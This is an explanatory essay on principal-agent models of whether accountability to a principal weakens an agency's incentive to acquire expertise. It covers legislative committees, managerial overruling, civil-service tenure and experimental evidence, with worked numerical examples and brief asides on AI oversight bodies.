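# Does accountability to a principal reduce an agency's incentive to acquire expertise?

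## What accountability and expertise mean, and why they might conflict

In economics and political science, a principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. A legislature is the principal of a regulatory agency, and a company's board is the principal of the managers under it. The standard reason for delegating to a government agency is that it knows more about the subject than the people it serves. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, traces this rationale back at least to the sociologist Max Weber and the legal scholar James Landis, and sees little sign that anyone has seriously challenged it.

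An agency has to invest effort to acquire expertise. Stephenson's *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007) uses asbestos as an example. The US Environmental Protection Agency knows a good deal about toxic substances in general, but it can find out how a ban on asbestos would affect cancer rates and industry's costs only by spending staff, money and time on the question. Whether it makes that effort depends on how much it values the answer, which depends in part on who can reverse its decision, dismiss its staff or rate it poorly afterwards. So the arrangements that hold an agency accountable may also reduce its expertise or, under some conditions, increase it.

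The same question arises for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Third-party auditors check these companies' claims and practices, while internal safety teams assess the models' risks and advise on their release. Would making either group more accountable, for instance to a board or a regulator, leave it knowing less about the systems it examines?

### Agencies, overseers and expertise

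An agency is the expert body or person that acts or advises for the principal (economists usually say "agent"). It can be a ministry, a legislative committee, a junior manager or an auditor. An overseer is whoever reviews the agency's work. This is often the principal, but it can be a third body, such as a court that strikes down an environmental rule written by an agency acting for the legislature. An overseer's wishes can differ from the principal's, and the principal's from the public's. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, warns that making the agency more responsive may be no improvement when the principal itself wants the wrong thing. Whether accountability reduces learning is therefore a narrower question than whether accountability is good.

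In a footnote to the 2007 article, Stephenson separates three meanings of expertise: the probability that an agency will acquire the relevant information, possession of that information, and the ability to raise that probability with little effort. A trained toxicologist can easily learn about a substance she has never studied, while a clerk with the decisive study on file has the information but not the training. Stephenson's model uses the first meaning, which fits the question best because a change in accountability can alter how hard an agency tries this year without changing its staff's training or the information it already has.

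Most earlier work on political control took the agency's knowledge as given, and on that assumption there is little conflict between accountability and expertise. As Stephenson accepts, if an agency already has the facts and the principal can check them, the principal will always want the power to overrule it, since using that power does not reduce what is known. The conflict appears once someone has to gather the facts.

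### What learning is worth to an agency

The value of information is how much better off an agency expects to be if it learns the facts before a decision than if it does not. Stephenson's 2011 article expresses this as the difference between two amounts: the research payoff, which is what the agency expects from the final decision if it does the research, and the default payoff, which is what it expects if it learns nothing more.

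In Stephenson's 2007 model, the agency chooses a probability *p* of learning the truth and incurs a cost *c(p)*, which rises at an increasing rate and without limit as *p* approaches 1. If information is worth *V* to the agency, it maximises *pV − c(p)*, so it raises *p* until the marginal cost, *c′(p)*, equals *V*. Anything that lowers *V* therefore lowers expertise, even if the staff are as clever and honest as before.

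Stephenson's 2011 article illustrates this with a small numerical example. An agency must set the strictness of a rule between 0 and 100. The agency thinks the ideal strictness equals the level of risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Its payoff is 100 minus the distance between the rule and the risk. If it learns nothing, it chooses 50, misses by 25 on average and expects a payoff of 75. If it learns the risk, it gets 100, so the information is worth 25 to it.

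That figure depends on the agency being able to act on what it finds. If a statute fixed the strictness at 50 whatever the evidence, the agency's expected payoff would be 75 with or without research, so information would have no value to it. The figure also depends on how much the agency cares about the outcome. If every payoff were halved, the value of information would fall to 12.5.

Stephenson then adds a legislature that can inspect the agency's evidence and replace its choice, and that prefers a rule 10 points laxer than the agency does at every level of risk. If nobody knows the risk, the legislature sets the rule at 40 and the agency's expected payoff is 74, one point less than if left alone. If the agency has learned the risk, the legislature uses that knowledge to set the rule exactly 10 points below the one the agency prefers, and the agency gets 90. The value of information to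 the agency therefore drops from 25 to 16. The legislature's bias hardly matters when nobody knows the risk, because the rule would probably be far from the agency's ideal anyway, but it takes a full 10 points from an informed agency.

But this result assumes that the legislature disagrees with the agency as much when the facts are known as when they are not. Stephenson describes a case where an agency and a legislature might agree that a chemical should be banned if it causes cancer and left alone if it does not, but disagree about what to do while the science is unclear, with the agency favouring safety and the legislature favouring leaving industry alone. If the legislature in the example sets strictness equal to the risk whenever the agency has established it, but at only 20 when nobody knows the risk, the agency's payoff is 66 by default and 100 if it does research. Information is then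 worth 34 to the agency, more than it was with no overseer, because the agency can avoid an outcome it dislikes only by producing evidence. The same power to overrule can therefore raise or lower the agency's incentive to learn, depending on whether the two still disagree once the facts are known.

Left alone, an agency will probably learn less than it should, and that is the baseline for judging these effects. Stephenson borrows an argument from the economist Gordon Tullock about a judge with a hard case. Thinking the case through takes time and effort, while almost all the benefit of a better ruling goes to other people, so even a conscientious judge will tend to stop too soon. An official may instead study a problem for years because delay suits her, but Stephenson expects too little research to be more common than too much. Accountability that encourages learning could therefore be worth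 having for that reason alone, apart from any control it gives the principal, but if it discourages learning, it makes an existing shortage worse.

### Four instruments of accountability

Accountability covers any arrangement that lets an overseer overrule, block, remove, reward or punish an agency. Real institutions usually combine several of these powers, and people who call for "more accountability" seldom say which they mean. These powers do not all affect the value of information in the same way.

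Overruling means that the overseer replaces the agency's choice with its own, as the legislature does in the example. When the overseer can also read all the evidence, the agency becomes in effect a research assistant whose findings influence the decision but whose recommendation does not. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the best-known model of how this power weakens a subordinate's incentive to learn.

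An overseer that can only block an agency may stop a proposal or burden it with procedure, but cannot write a replacement. Because the agency keeps control over the content, the overseer has less scope to use the agency's findings for its own ends, which gives the agency more reason to do research. But the agency has less reason to research a proposal that will probably be blocked, since the work would be wasted. In Stephenson's 2007 model of burdensome procedures, which effect is stronger depends on what the agency would have done if it had learned nothing.

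When an official is removed, she loses her post and a successor makes the decision. An official who expects to be gone in a year will not be there to use what she learns, and some of that knowledge, such as how the agency's records system works, is worth little anywhere else. Economists call such knowledge relationship-specific. The threat of removal also gives officials a reason to look competent, which is not quite the same as being well informed. In a doctoral thesis on political appointees and elected representatives, Lindsey Gailmard (2023) argues that the possibility of removal makes them anxious to demonstrate skill, which distorts the policies they choose.

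Stephenson gives several reasons why paying an agency to learn, or fining it for neglecting to, works badly in government. The principal often cannot tell how much research the agency did, and cannot easily judge the quality of a decision afterwards, particularly when its consequences take decades to appear. The principal may also break its promise to pay, and rules on the salaries of judges and civil servants leave little room for bonuses.

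An overseer can better encourage expertise if it can at least see effort, such as the studies an agency commissioned or the tests it ran. It can then grant wide discretion, meaning a broad range of choices it will not reverse, to agencies that have visibly done the work, and withhold it from those that have not. Stephenson treats this as a way to reward research when money is unavailable. It works less well when the visible work is a poor measure of learning, because an agency can then gain discretion by producing documents without learning much.

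### How the argument began in studies of Congress

An early formal version of the argument appears in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987), which asked why a majority of the US House of Representatives would vote to limit its own power. From the 1870s onwards, the House increasingly used procedures that stopped members from amending bills from its committees. After 1883, a simple majority could adopt a "special order" setting the terms of debate for a particular bill, and some of these orders prohibited all amendments.

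In their model, the full chamber, or "floor", is the principal and the committee is the agency. A policy *p* leads to an outcome *p + w*, where *w* is a random shock between 0 and 1 that nobody knows at the start. The floor wants an outcome of 0 and the committee wants something higher. The committee can spend resources to learn *w*. The floor sees whether the committee has done so, but not what it found. Under an open rule, the floor may rewrite the committee's bill as it likes, which amounts to overruling the committee. Under a closed rule, the floor must either accept the bill as written or keep the existing policy, which amounts to blocking the bill.

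Under the open rule, the committee is tempted to skew its bill towards the outcome it prefers. Knowing this, the floor treats the bill as a rough guide to *w* and sets a policy that hits its own target on average. The committee has then done all the work of learning, but it gets only a little less uncertainty and no shift in policy towards its preferred outcome. If the two sides' preferred outcomes differ by at least a quarter of the shock's range, the floor can infer nothing from the bill, and the committee will not learn however little effort it takes.

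Under the closed rule, the floor cannot rewrite the bill, so an informed committee can often obtain exactly the outcome it wants, as long as the floor prefers that outcome to the existing policy. This influence over policy rewards the committee for its research. Suppose the committee's and floor's preferred outcomes are a tenth of the range apart, and the existing policy suits the floor on average. Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas then imply that expertise is worth about 0.053 to the committee under the open rule and about 0.088 under the closed rule, on a scale where complete uncertainty lowers each side's payoff by 0.083.

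The floor has to decide whether the committee's expertise is worth accepting policy closer to what the committee wants. When the two want similar things, the floor does better under a closed rule, which bars amendments, even if the committee would have acquired the expertise anyway. As their preferences move apart, the closed rule is worth adopting only if the committee would otherwise learn nothing. Once the gap exceeds roughly a fifth of the range, the floor does better to keep its power to amend and accept an uninformed committee.

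The floor always keeps a veto and gains by exchanging a stronger means of control for a weaker one, so the model does not compare accountability with its absence. The floor must also be able to commit in advance not to amend the committee's bill, because it will want to do so once the committee has revealed its findings. Gilligan and Krehbiel point to the economic upheaval of the late nineteenth century as a time when the effects of new laws were unusually hard to foresee, which fits their explanation but does not test it.

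Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, extended the problem from committees to government agencies. In her model, a coalition of legislators designs an agency's procedures and thereby chooses how independent the agency will be and what preferences it is likely to have. Procedures that promote technically sound decisions let policy drift from what the coalition intended, while procedures that secure political control yield little new technical information. The best design may put competence first, put control first, or balance the two, depending on how uncertain the legislators are about the technical facts and about the politics.

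As Stephenson notes, Bawn assumes rather than shows that an agency's incentive to acquire expertise rises with its discretion, and she works out what a legislature should do about it. The assumption is hard to test by observation because principals also give more discretion to agencies that already know more. Expert agencies would therefore tend to have more discretion even if discretion did not lead them to learn more.

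Later authors derived the link from what the agency wants and what its overseer can do. Aghion and Tirole derived it from the risk that a well-informed superior will overrule a subordinate. In a model of the civil service that Magazinnik summarises in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, officials acquire expertise only if they are rewarded with greater discretion. However, Stephenson also cites a 2005 result by the economist Dezső Szalay in which a principal gets more learning by taking discretion away. The principal forbids the moderate options, so an agency that has not done its research must gamble on an extreme one.

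## A manager who can overrule a subordinate

The legislature in Stephenson's example does no research of its own, but managers often do. A chief executive can look into a proposed factory herself while the head of the division does the same, and if she learns enough, she no longer needs his advice. In Aghion and Tirole's model of this case, the principal (the manager) and the agency (the subordinate) each decide how much effort to put into learning, and each one's effort affects the value of the other's.

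### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is actual control over it. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who may approve whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole, building on Weber, explain this gap by differences in information. A principal can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same thing, because she would risk choosing something worse.

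Real authority can therefore pass between the manager and the subordinate without a change in the rules, because it goes to whoever is informed. Becoming informed takes effort, and how much effort is worth making depends on who is likely to make the final decision.

### What each side gains from learning

There are at least three possible projects, which all look alike at the start. Each side knows that at least one of them would hurt it badly, so a party that has learned nothing would rather do nothing, which gives both sides zero, than pick at random. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of B, and the agency's favourite would bring it a private benefit of b, such as new skills, a better career or easier work.

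Congruence measures how much one side's favourite project benefits the other. The principal expects αB if the agency's favourite goes ahead, and the agency expects βb if the principal's favourite does, where α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the chance that the two sides prefer the same one.

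The principal chooses E, her probability of learning what every project would pay, at a cost g_P(E). The agency chooses its own probability, e, at a cost g_A(e). Both costs rise at an increasing rate. An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agency recommends. If only the agency is informed, it recommends its favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, there is no project. While the principal keeps formal authority, the expected payoffs are therefore:

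- principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- agency: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

Each side raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Without learning, the principal can expect eαB from the agency's recommendation, and with it she gets B. Her condition is

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E).

She checks more when the decision matters more to her, and less when the agency is diligent and shares her aims. The agency's knowledge counts only if she has failed to learn, which happens with probability 1 − E, and it is then worth b. Its condition is

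(1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

The left-hand side is the value of information to the agency, and it falls as E rises. When the principal investigates more herself, the agency's research is redundant more often, so the agency does less of it. β does not appear in this condition because an informed principal gives the agency βb whether or not it has studied the projects. Her knowledge can make the agency better off while reducing its incentive to do research.

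Now suppose that she delegates formal authority. An informed agency chooses its own favourite and she cannot stop it. If she alone is informed, she suggests her favourite and the agency accepts, since the alternative is no project. The two conditions become

(1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e).

Her knowledge now matters only when the agency has none, so she learns less than before, and the agency learns more.

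Comparing the agency's two conditions separates two ways the principal's chance of learning discourages the agency from acquiring information. If she knew nothing, information would be worth the full b to the agency. When she can overrule it, her chance of learning reduces that value by Eb. For a given E, delegation restores (1 − β)Eb, the part due to the threat of overruling. The remaining βEb is lost even when the agency has the last word, because it can partly rely on a superior who is also looking into the matter. Some of what looks like resentment of interference may therefore be free-riding.

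The superior can also be an AI system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a 2020 result by Athey and colleagues in which workers have less incentive to learn when an AI system frequently decides for them.

### An illustration with numbers

As an illustration, suppose that B = 1, b = 0.8 and α = β = 0.5. The effort of learning reduces the agency's payoff by e²/2 and the principal's by kE²/2, where a higher k means a busier principal. When k = 2 and the principal has formal authority, the conditions are 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 0.8(1 − E) = e, which give E = 0.375 and e = 0.5. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

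| Arrangement | E | e | Principal's payoff | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal keeps authority, k = 2 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.391 | 0.275 |
| Principal keeps authority, k = 4 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.389 | 0.289 |
| Principal keeps authority but cannot learn | 0 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| Principal delegates authority, k = 2 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.391 | 0.331 |

When k doubles, the principal learns less than half as often and needs twice as much effort for any given chance of learning, yet she ends up almost as well off because the agency works harder. The agency's real authority, meaning the chance that it is informed and she is not, rises from 31% to 56%, although its formal rights don't change. A principal who could learn nothing would do slightly better than she does at either value of k.

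At k = 2, delegation leaves the principal equally well off. She gets her favourite project less often, but she gets some project more often and puts less effort into checking. The agency is clearly better off. Aghion and Tirole treat the agency's gain as a separate reason to delegate, because an agency that values the right to decide may accept lower pay or give way on another decision in return. This reason would hold even if delegation didn't change anyone's effort.

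A change in congruence breaks the tie. If α is 0.8, so that the agency's favourite usually suits the principal, her payoff is 0.616 under delegation and 0.541 under control. If α is 0.2, her payoff is 0.166 under delegation and 0.295 under control. Delegating then raises the agency's chance of learning from 0.43 to 0.75 but lowers her payoff by more than two-fifths, because the agency uses what it learns to choose its own favourite, which usually doesn't suit her.

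Once the principal has delegated, more learning by the agency can directly hurt her. Her payoff changes with e at a rate of (α − E)B, which is negative when E, her chance of being informed, exceeds α, the chance that the agency's favourite suits her. She would then prefer the agency to stay ignorant and take her suggestion. If she keeps authority, extra learning by the agency always helps her for a given E, because she relies on its recommendation only when she is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole infer that principals should keep the decisions they already understand from long experience and delegate the ones that are new to them.

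In the model, an agency's trust in its principal (a high β) weakens the case for delegation. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the illustration, the principal's payoff under control stays at 0.391, but her payoff under delegation falls to 0.368, because an agency content with her choices leaves more of the research to her. A high α, by contrast, favours delegation here, so "shared goals" is too loose a description of when delegation benefits the principal.

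Authority also affects whether the agency passes on what it already knows. Suppose it has a shortlist of serious projects that would make the principal's research easier, lowering k from 4 to 2. If she has the final say, sharing the list cuts the agency's payoff from 0.289 to 0.275, so the agency withholds it. If the agency has the final say, sharing the list raises its payoff from 0.325 to 0.331. More generally, Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from better informing its superior only when β is greater than e, that is, when it expects more from her being informed than from being left to decide. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with a robot's incentive to share the information a person needs to use its off switch.

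### When closer checking improves effort

The result depends on the agency caring which project goes ahead. If b = 0, the agency would gain nothing from information under either arrangement, so delegation would not lead it to study anything. The model does not fit an official who is indifferent to policy or an employee who cares only about leaving work on time.

This effect also depends on pay being a poor substitute for authority. In the basic model, either the agency does not respond to bonuses or no contract can specify the principal's profit. When Aghion and Tirole let the principal pay a bonus if she gets her profit, the agency works harder and she has less to gain from checking, so its real authority grows. If the bonus is large enough, the agency always recommends the option she prefers. They cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses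 through budgets and bonuses and otherwise left them largely alone. It was heavily involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to reward. If that account is right, head office interfered most where bonuses could least easily make up for the lost initiative.

The last condition is that nobody knows the right action in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows from the start what would be wrong, such as cheating on taxes or stealing from the company, and the only doubt is whether someone has done it. Closer checking then improves behaviour by raising the chance of catching the culprit. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agency must discover which action is best, and a principal who discovers it first weakens the link between the agency's work and the outcome.

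Many jobs contain both kinds of task. A bank can check that a loan officer took no bribe and really visited the borrower, and it can also replace his judgement of the borrower with its own. The two models together suggest that more checking would make him more careful, while more overruling would give him less reason to get to know the borrower. A complaint about "too much oversight" is hard to assess without knowing which kind it refers to.

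Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, show that a principal's checking can encourage initiative too, even when nobody knows the right action. In their model, the agency searches for an idea and the principal then investigates whether it is good. Her research may reveal that the idea would harm them both, and the agency then benefits when she rejects it. As long as she keeps the final say, more research by her raises the agency's effort if the ideas she would reject would, on average, have hurt the agency.

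For example, suppose that 60% of ideas are worth 1 to both sides, 25% are worth −1 to both, and 15% are worth 1 to the agency and −1 to the principal. If nobody investigates, the agency expects 0.5 from an idea. If the principal always investigates and rejects whatever is bad for her, the agency expects 0.6, because she blocks more ideas that are bad for the agency than ideas that are good for it. If instead 15% of ideas are bad for both and 25% are good only for the agency, her research lowers the agency's expectation from 0.7 to 0.6 and discourages the agency.

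Aghion and Tirole largely leave this possibility out. In their model an informed agency never makes a mistake about its own interests, so the principal has no such mistakes to correct. Orzach and Quist give the example of Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one, and whose designers often described his interventions as motivating. The story comes from a biography and doesn't test their argument, but it describes a superior whose knowledge made other people's work more likely to succeed. Orzach and Quist also point out a selection bias. Principals in their model delegate only when delegation encourages the agency, so a researcher who looked only at cases of delegation would conclude that it always does.

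Delegation can also reduce an agency's effort. Aghion and Tirole concede this in a footnote about an agency that already knows of a project it would like reasonably well but that would harm the principal. Suppose this project is worth 0.5 to the agency in the illustration above. Under delegation, the agency can choose this project without doing any work, so finding its favourite, worth 0.8, gains it only 0.3. It then chooses e = 0.3, less than the 0.5 it would choose if the principal kept authority at k = 2.

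They answer that she should rule out the safe project from the start or, if its nature becomes clear only later, keep a veto for that case. Szalay's principal does something similar by forbidding the moderate options. The footnote matters because many real jobs offer an easy choice that an uninformed person can accept, such as doing what the office did last year. Orzach and Quist also review a smaller group of later models in which the agency's effort improves its proposal for the principal. She can then punish low effort by rejecting a poor proposal, but only if she has kept the right to reject it.

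### Why a promise not to interfere is hard to keep

The agency will not believe a principal who keeps her formal authority but promises to use it sparingly. In the illustration with k = 2, she would do best to fix E at one-sixth in advance. The agency would respond with e = 0.667, and her payoff would be 0.417, compared with 0.391 without the commitment. But once the agency had made its effort, she could increase her payoff to 0.444 by raising E to one-third. The agency can foresee this, so both sides go back to the efforts in the first row of the table.

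*Hands Off! How Organizational Design Can Make Delegation Credible* defines delegation as credible when not overruling employees is a rational strategy for managers and everyone knows that it is. A sincere announcement isn't enough, because the manager may still find a good reason to step in later.

A principal can make the promise believable by being too busy to break it. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with several subordinates and call her overloaded if adding one more would reduce her profit, holding everyone's effort fixed. They find that she should always take on enough subordinates to be overloaded, because each addition leaves her less time for the others, who then show more initiative. Taking up golf would not have the same effect, because it is easier to cancel a game when an interesting decision comes up than to get rid of a dozen departments that need her attention.

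Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week the principal spends investigating means lost sales, so she approves the proposal with little or no checking. It also helps if decisions are expensive to reverse. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the agency can start work without permission and the principal can stop it only at considerable expense, so she steps in only when a great deal is at stake. They compare this with a president whom the legislature can remove only by impeachment, and with managers who keep control of a company unless someone mounts a takeover.

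Several principals may interfere less than one, because each leaves the checking to the others. If two equal partners replace the single principal in the illustration, each with the same cost of learning (k = 2) and half the profit, the chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 0.375 to about 0.28, and the agency's effort rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. Aghion and Tirole do not claim this always happens. If the cost of learning rises steeply enough, several partners who each make a small effort may together know more than a single principal who makes a large one. And where the principals want different things, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other, or any one of them may be able to block its proposal.

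A principal who deals with many subordinates over time can also build a reputation for restraint. In Aghion and Tirole's sketch, she overrules a subordinate only when the choice would cause her a loss, and lets it stand when it is merely second best. In a single encounter, an informed principal would always impose her favourite option. With many subordinates, she holds back because one unnecessary intervention would make later ones work less.

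Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's 1999 paper on authority inside firms centres on informal arrangements of this kind. A boss can tell a subordinate that a decision is his, but courts will not normally enforce that promise, and she can take it back. Baker and his coauthors describe subordinates' decision rights as "loaned not owned" (quoted in Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, 2010, *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes*). The arrangement can be sustained by a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because breaking it would spoil their future dealings. This contract is weakest when a single decision matters more to the boss than those dealings do. Job security offers civil servants another form of protection for the effort they put into learning, by reducing the threat of removal.

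In the early 1990s, the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon became famous for a "spaghetti organization" that brought elements of the market into the company and gave employees wide freedom to decide. *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* uses the organization's rise and decline to argue that such designs are hard to sustain because managers cannot credibly commit to leaving delegated decisions alone. A single company's history can illustrate that argument but cannot show how much of the decline was due to broken promises.

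### Evidence from laboratories and a bank

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a game for 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair, a principal and an agency, saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the hidden cards, the principal's favourite paid the principal 40 points, the agency's favourite paid the agency 40 points, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agency. Both players then chose how much to pay for a better chance of seeing all the cards, and the player without the right to choose could recommend a card to the other.

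People used authority much as the model assumes. Principals who had kept the right to choose and had seen the cards picked their own favourite every time, and those who had seen nothing followed the recommendation in 94% of cases. Having the right to choose raised effort, as predicted, but the gap was wider than predicted because players with the right put in more effort than the model predicts and those without it put in less. Between 30% and 50% of players without the right, depending on the version of the game, put in no effort at all, although a little effort cost almost nothing. On this evidence, the loss of initiative is larger than the model predicts, at least for a substantial minority of people.

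Principals were also reluctant to delegate. In the two versions where the agency's favourite was worth 35 points to the principal, she should in theory always delegate, but principals did so in only 36% and 43% of rounds. Those who delegated earned on average 30% and 45% more than those who did not. Most principals who kept control would have earned more by delegating even on their own estimates of how hard the agency would work, so poor expectations of the agency don't explain the reluctance. Inexperience doesn't explain all of it either, because in a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated in only 57% of the last 25 rounds.

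Fehr and colleagues suggest that people dislike being overruled and anticipate regret. A principal who had delegated and then been overruled was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who had learned nothing. Principals in real organisations may therefore keep control even when they lose both expertise and money by doing so. The result may not carry over fully from the laboratory, because the participants played for modest sums and the experimenters made sure that each side cared which card was chosen, which an employer cannot do so easily.

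In the game that Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues ran in Amsterdam, a manager always made the final choice. She first decided whether to pay to monitor the worker, who saw her decision before choosing whether to gather information. If she monitored, she learned everything the worker found out. Otherwise, she saw only the worker's recommendation and, in some versions, what the recommended project would pay.

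The theory predicted that managers would monitor only when their interests were close but not identical to the worker's. If both wanted the same project, monitoring would waste money. If they wanted very different ones, monitoring would stop the worker from learning, so the manager would do better to choose to stay uninformed. Managers' choices followed this pattern. Monitoring reduced learning when interests were weakly aligned, as predicted. When interests were identical, it significantly increased learning, although the theory predicted no effect. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues think these workers took monitoring as a sign of support. The effect of monitoring on motivation therefore depended on what workers expected the manager to do with the information.

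In a more recent experiment, *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) studied workers who already knew the facts. The workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when the two conflicted. Managers often kept authority and relied on what the workers told them. Because the workers did not have to work to learn the facts, the manager's control could not discourage them from learning.

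A foreign-owned commercial bank in Argentina changed the hierarchy of its corporate division between 1999 and 2001. *Initiative, incentives and soft information* (Liberti, 2004) used the bank's credit approval records and surveys in which client firms rated their account managers' effort. According to the published version, loan officers who received more authority put more effort into producing and using soft information, meaning knowledge of a borrower that is hard to put into numbers. They also relied on it more, relative to hard data, than colleagues who received only part of that authority or none.

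This is what the model would predict, and the evidence comes from people doing their normal jobs. However, the bank gave its officers more authority and reduced its oversight of them in the same reorganisation, so it is hard to separate the effect of having the last word from the effect of being watched less. Field studies of autonomy among public officials face a similar difficulty. The officers' greater effort also does not establish that the bank made better loans. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that would depend on how far the borrowers the officers preferred were also good for the bank.

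## Civil servants with secure jobs and policy discretion

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate uses what it learns straight away, on one decision. But a civil servant who spends two years learning how a pension system works gets most of the reward later, and only if she still has the post and some say over pensions. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modelled this problem and concluded that she needs both a secure job and policy discretion to make the effort, and that only officials who care about policy will respond to these incentives.

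### The hold-up problem

Other employers will pay for only some of what an official learns. Bertelli and Lewis, in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (2013), give examples from the US government. Knowing how to write regulations, or whom to call in Congress about a problem, has value outside the agency. Knowing how to use the agency's antiquated database, or when its key staff have their birthdays, may be relationship-specific, meaning that it has no value elsewhere.

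Relationship-specific expertise creates what economists call a hold-up problem. The official must make the effort to learn first, but other people decide whether she benefits from it. The government may end her employment, or keep her and use her knowledge for policies she dislikes. If she expects either, she may decide not to learn.

### Zealots and slackers

Gailmard and Patty model the agency as a single official and the principal as a legislature. In each of two periods, the outcome is the official's policy plus a random shock, and the legislature wants an outcome of 0. The legislature sets the official's discretion, D, and she may choose any policy from −D to D.

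Officials come in two types, which the legislature cannot tell apart. A "zealot" cares about outcomes and prefers an outcome somewhat above 0, while a "slacker" cares only about pay. A new official decides whether to acquire expertise at cost c. In each period she serves, expertise lets her observe the shock before she chooses a policy. After the first period, she can leave for a job that pays w, more than the government wage r. If she tries to stay, she keeps her post with probability ρ. If she goes, a new official of unknown type takes over. When the legislature sets her discretion for the second period, it knows whether she acquired expertise.

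A slacker never learns, because expertise does not raise her pay, and she leaves for the better-paid job. A zealot who plans to stay will learn if

G + ρ[S − (w − r)] > c.

This is a rearranged form of Gailmard and Patty's condition. G is how much expertise improves the first period's policy from the civil servant's point of view. S is how much better, from her point of view, the second period's policy would be if she made it instead of a successor. Job security, ρ, affects only the second period.

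Suppose, for example, that the shock is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 and that zealots want an outcome of 2. One recruit in four is a zealot, the outside job pays 1 more than the government on the same scale as policy, and expertise costs 6. An uninformed official misses her preferred outcome by 5 on average. The legislature's best choice is to let her set any policy from −8 to 8. With that discretion, an expert zealot misses by 0.4 on average, so G is 4.6. A successor would miss by 3.85 on average, so S is 3.45, and staying is worth 2.45 after subtracting the lost pay. The table gives the value of expertise to the zealot in four cases.

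| | Certain to lose the job | Certain to keep the job |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion from −8 to 8 | 4.60 | 7.05 |

Only a zealot with both job security and discretion would pay 6 to learn the shock. If the legislature fixes the policy at 0, she can't use what she learns, however long she stays. If she has discretion but is sure to lose her job, she benefits for only one period, which doesn't cover the cost. With discretion, she needs at least a 57% chance of keeping her job for learning to be worthwhile. The legislature benefits too, because its average miss falls from 5 under an uninformed official with no discretion to 1.8 under an expert, even though the expert usually delivers an outcome of 2 rather than 0.

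Tenure is necessary here partly because Gailmard and Patty consider only expertise that takes too much effort to be worth acquiring for one period but could be worth acquiring for two. If the effort were 4 in the illustration, a zealot would learn even if she were sure to lose her job. If it were 8, even complete job security would not be enough to make her learn. The argument for tenure is therefore strongest for expertise that must be used for a long time to justify the effort of acquiring it.

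### Clerks or committed experts

The model has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the legislature grants no discretion, no official acquires expertise, and every official leaves after one period. Gailmard and Patty call this a "regime of clerkship", after the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. It would suit a patronage system that rotates jobs among party supporters.

Clerkship can also be the legislature's best choice. Expertise adds little if a policy's effects are easy to predict, and if the available experts want something very different from the legislature, their knowledge may not be worth the shift in policy. In the illustration, the best discretion for a known expert is 10 minus the distance between her preferred outcome and the legislature's, so an expert whose preferred outcome is 10 gets none.

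In the second kind, "politicized competence", zealots learn and try to stay, while slackers do neither. The legislature gives an experienced expert at least as much discretion as a newcomer. It doesn't have to promise this in advance, because once the expert knows the subject, the legislature does better by letting her use her knowledge. Aghion and Tirole's principal is instead tempted to break a promise not to interfere. The difference arises partly because Gailmard and Patty's legislature cannot review the official's choice and overrule it within the same period. If it could, she would again have less incentive to learn.

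No equilibrium of the model produces "neutral competence", the ideal of expert officials with no agenda of their own, which the founders of the American civil service hoped to achieve. The legislature would like this best, since an expert slacker, who does not care about policy, would carry out its wishes. But discretion over policy is the only reward for learning, and slackers don't value it, so the slackers in the model have no reason to become experts.

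Low pay helps the legislature by driving slackers out. If the government paid more than other employers, slackers would stay too, and they still would not acquire expertise. But if pay is too low, even zealots will not acquire expertise. In the illustration, a zealot with complete job security would not do so if the outside job paid over 2.05 more than the government.

A larger supply of zealots can reduce learning. If nine in ten recruits were zealots, a zealot already in the job could expect her successor to care about policy and to study it. S would fall to 0.46, which is less than the extra pay she could earn elsewhere, so she would do better to leave the work to someone else. Gailmard and Patty describe expert administration as a public good among zealots, because each of them benefits from it no matter who does the learning.

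The Pendleton Act of 1883 created a framework for the American civil service, but presidents established job security later, through a series of executive orders. Gailmard and Patty argue that job security helps to produce politicised experts, but they do not claim that the reformers adopted it for that purpose.

### Conflict, pay and portable skills

Job security and discretion would encourage zealots to acquire expertise even if they wanted exactly what the legislature wants. They would then use that expertise to serve the legislature faithfully, so the claim that expertise comes only with bias depends on some policy conflict between the two.

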